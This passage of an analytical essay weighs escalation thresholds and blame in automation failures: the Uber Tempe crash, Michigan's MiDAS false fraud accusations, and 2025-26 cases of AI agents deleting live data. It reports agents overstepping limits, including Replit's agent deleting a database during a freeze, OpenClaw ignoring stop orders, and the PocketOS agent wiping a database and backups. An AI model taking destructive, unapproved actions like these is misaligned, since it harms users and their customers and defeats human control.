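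The legal outcomes for Uber and its backup driver, Vasquez, differed more. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reports that a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone.

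Uber did face other consequences. It reached a settlement with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and Arizona suspended its tests. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also put a second person back in the car and phased out the one-second wait.

### Michigan: accusations without a reviewer

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and penalise them automatically. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the results, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

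MiDAS acted on its own flags, so each wrongful accusation counts here as a missed error, although a fraud investigator would call it a false alarm. The agency had set the escalation threshold so that almost no claims went to a person for review. It was trying to avoid paying people who were cheating, and to avoid the cost of examining claims by hand. The University of Michigan (2024) lists the aims as efficiency, less fraud and more revenue.

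The system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies the 93% only to findings that no person had reviewed. Appeals give a similar figure of 92%, since the state auditor found that only 8% of decisions upheld the fraud finding (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all the accusations. The University of Michigan estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, which would be roughly 80% of the cases.

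Under the cost formula, review is clearly worthwhile at any of these rates. Suppose a careful check had cost $100 and caught every mistake. With 93% of accusations wrong, checking would have been worth the money if a false accusation did more than about $108 of harm. But the agency had a financial reason not to check. Like the shop that wrongly refuses a refund, it gained from an error until somebody challenged it, because it collected repayments and large penalties from people who owed nothing.

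The auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. The state took money from their wages and income tax refunds and seized other assets, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

A 2017 settlement made it possible to reverse false findings and refund people. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate 2015 lawsuit over the seizures, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The amount was less than half of what the system cost to build. Split among 40,000 people, it would come to $500 each, but only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date could receive a share (Michigan Public, 2022). Those who qualified were due more than the agency had falsely said they owed, and could apply to a hardship fund for more (State of Michigan, 2023). They had gone without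 the money for years, and Michigan's taxpayers paid for the settlement.

### Agents that deleted live data

The best-known agent failures of 2025 and 2026 are deletions. No independent board has investigated them as the NTSB investigated the Guam and Tempe crashes, so the accounts come mostly from the users and companies involved.

#### Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning nothing was to change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin questioned the agent and got the reply that it had run commands without permission. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Replit didn't dispute the deletion.

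Lemkin had tried to set the threshold in words, but nothing in the software enforced it. The Stack and NDTV report that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit began separating the development database from the live one and planned a mode that would let the agent only discuss changes. These fixes suggest that Replit had put speed and ease of use ahead of safeguards, though Masad didn't describe this as a choice between false escalations and missed errors.

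Lemkin lost time, and Masad promised a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation. Replit also recovered the data, according to an interview with Masad quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The paper warns that people who build software by instructing an agent may overestimate what it can do. Lemkin instead asked how anyone could use in production a tool that ignored orders and deleted the database.

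#### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon rejected the story, attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise.

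PC Gamer reports that the newspaper's sources inside Amazon said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that an agent made it.

Both accounts could be true. Access controls determine what an agent can delete, while the escalation threshold determines whether it asks first. Amazon's explanation covers the access controls, but not whether somebody had switched off the approval request, approved it without reading it, or never received one. In each case, Amazon paid for the repair because it supplied the agent, administered the system and ran the service.

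#### OpenClaw

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tested the open-source agent OpenClaw for weeks on a small, unimportant inbox before connecting it to her main one in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act "until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue's screenshots show the agent ignoring her orders to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

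Yue set the threshold herself, at a sensible level. She told the agent to get approval for every action, but it could still delete messages without approval. Under Stripe's refund rule, by contrast, Stripe holds the money until somebody approves. The weeks of good results also came from a smaller inbox, so they were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the larger one. OpenClaw is free, so there was no subscription to refund, and Yue bore the loss along with some public embarrassment. One person asked whether she had done it deliberately as a test, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

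#### PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a single command to Railway, which hosted the data, it deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames the suppliers in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He criticises Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he says markets safety faster than it delivers it. Crane is not neutral, and the suppliers might reply that PocketOS chose to give an agent access to live data. But Railway restored the data and extended a policy of holding deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Tom's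 Hardware found no similar statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

A 48-hour hold lowers the cost of an error without adding any escalations. If a review costs $4 and the hold reduces the damage from a wrong deletion from $400 to $40, the best confidence threshold for acting without review falls from 99% to 90%, so the agent can ask less often. The hold came too late to help the rental companies, which had no say in how PocketOS used agents. Some of them couldn't operate without its software.

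### What case reports can't show

Case reports are good evidence of how a failure happened. They show combinations that a controlled experiment would probably miss, such as a temporary setting that stayed in place after a software replacement, or a safety driver whom nobody supervised. They can also establish who paid, at least when the settlement is public.

Accident and failure reports are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If that was the only fatal crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9,000 trips to one in two million. Even this range is misleading, since people count the trips on that route only because somebody died there. For the agent cases, nobody has published how many databases agents left alone that month, or how many deletions a permission prompt prevented.

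Case reports also rarely record the harm that a low threshold avoided, because investigators have nothing to examine when an accident doesn't happen. Uber's one-second wait may have prevented some sudden stops in traffic, and a few of those might have caused rear-end collisions.

Public bodies investigate missed errors because these errors cause visible harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, explains that the case qualifies because it directly harmed the company and its customers. A month of a clerk's time spent approving correct refunds would not qualify. Public bodies usually investigate false alarms only when the alarms help cause an accident, as at Milford Haven.

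Even a thorough investigation can find little about nuisance alarms afterwards. The NTSB asked the FAA for documents explaining why it had restricted the Guam warning, and the FAA could not give the specific reasons. The figure of 18 nuisance alarms a day comes from after the crash, when the settings were different. Investigators could estimate to the second how much time the missing warning would have given, but they could not estimate how much trouble the original alarms had caused.

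A manager who learns about agents mainly from accident and failure reports will tend to set the threshold too high, because the reports describe each harm in detail but leave out most of the cost of preventing it. A manager's weekly figures have the opposite bias, since they show the review work but few of the missed errors. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Does blame land on the nearest human?

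Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame a human who had only limited control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility in this comparison, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The argument holds only if blame falls on the person closest to the failure and that person had too little control to deserve so much of it.

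| Case | Nearest human | Where most of the blame went | That person's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | The captain | The crew, then the FAA | High |
| Tempe | The safety driver | The driver, then Uber | Real, but with no timely warning |
| Michigan | No reviewer | The state | None to assess |
| Replit | Lemkin | Replit, which accepted it | Low, since nothing enforced the freeze |
| Kiro | An Amazon engineer | Disputed | Disputed |
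| OpenClaw | Yue | Mostly Yue | Chose the set-up, but couldn't stop it remotely |
| PocketOS | Staff at PocketOS | Disputed | Disputed |

Tempe fits Elish's argument best. The driver was convicted of endangerment, while Uber, which had taken the second person out of the car and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, faced no charges. Still, watching the road was the driver's job, and she could have prevented the crash by doing it. The NTSB's findings support a narrower version of the argument, in which the operator was at fault but Uber had made that fault likely. The board noted that research consistently finds people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

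The NTSB placed primary blame for the Guam accident on the crew, but the captain was flying the aircraft and failed to react to a separate cockpit warning and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. The accident would probably have fitted the argument if investigators had blamed only the controller. They found the controller's work substandard, but they also held the FAA responsible for blocking the alert.

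Replit is the clearest exception. Its chief executive accepted responsibility within days, when Lemkin's posts were already drawing wide attention. A customer without an audience might have fared worse, since vendors' contracts usually make customers responsible for checking outputs and limit what they can recover.

Companies seem to direct blame away from whatever they sell. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed a user who was its own employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to blame its chatbot, but it sells flights rather than chatbots. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but companies have a clear incentive to protect their products, so a vendor's account of who was at fault deserves as much caution as a customer's.

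The operators who were blamed also weren't the ones who compensated the victims. Uber paid Herzberg's family and Michigan paid the claimants, because a driver or a clerk couldn't have covered losses on that scale. The operator's punishment tends to be a conviction, a lost job or public ridicule, none of which compensates the victim.

Michigan is the most worrying case for anyone designing an approval step. The state had no reviewer to blame, so it remained responsible. If it had paid clerks to approve hundreds of accusations a day, most of the false ones might still have gone through, but the state could have blamed the clerks. A company can shift blame to an agent's reviewers in the same way, even if they have no time to read the requests and no power to change the threshold.
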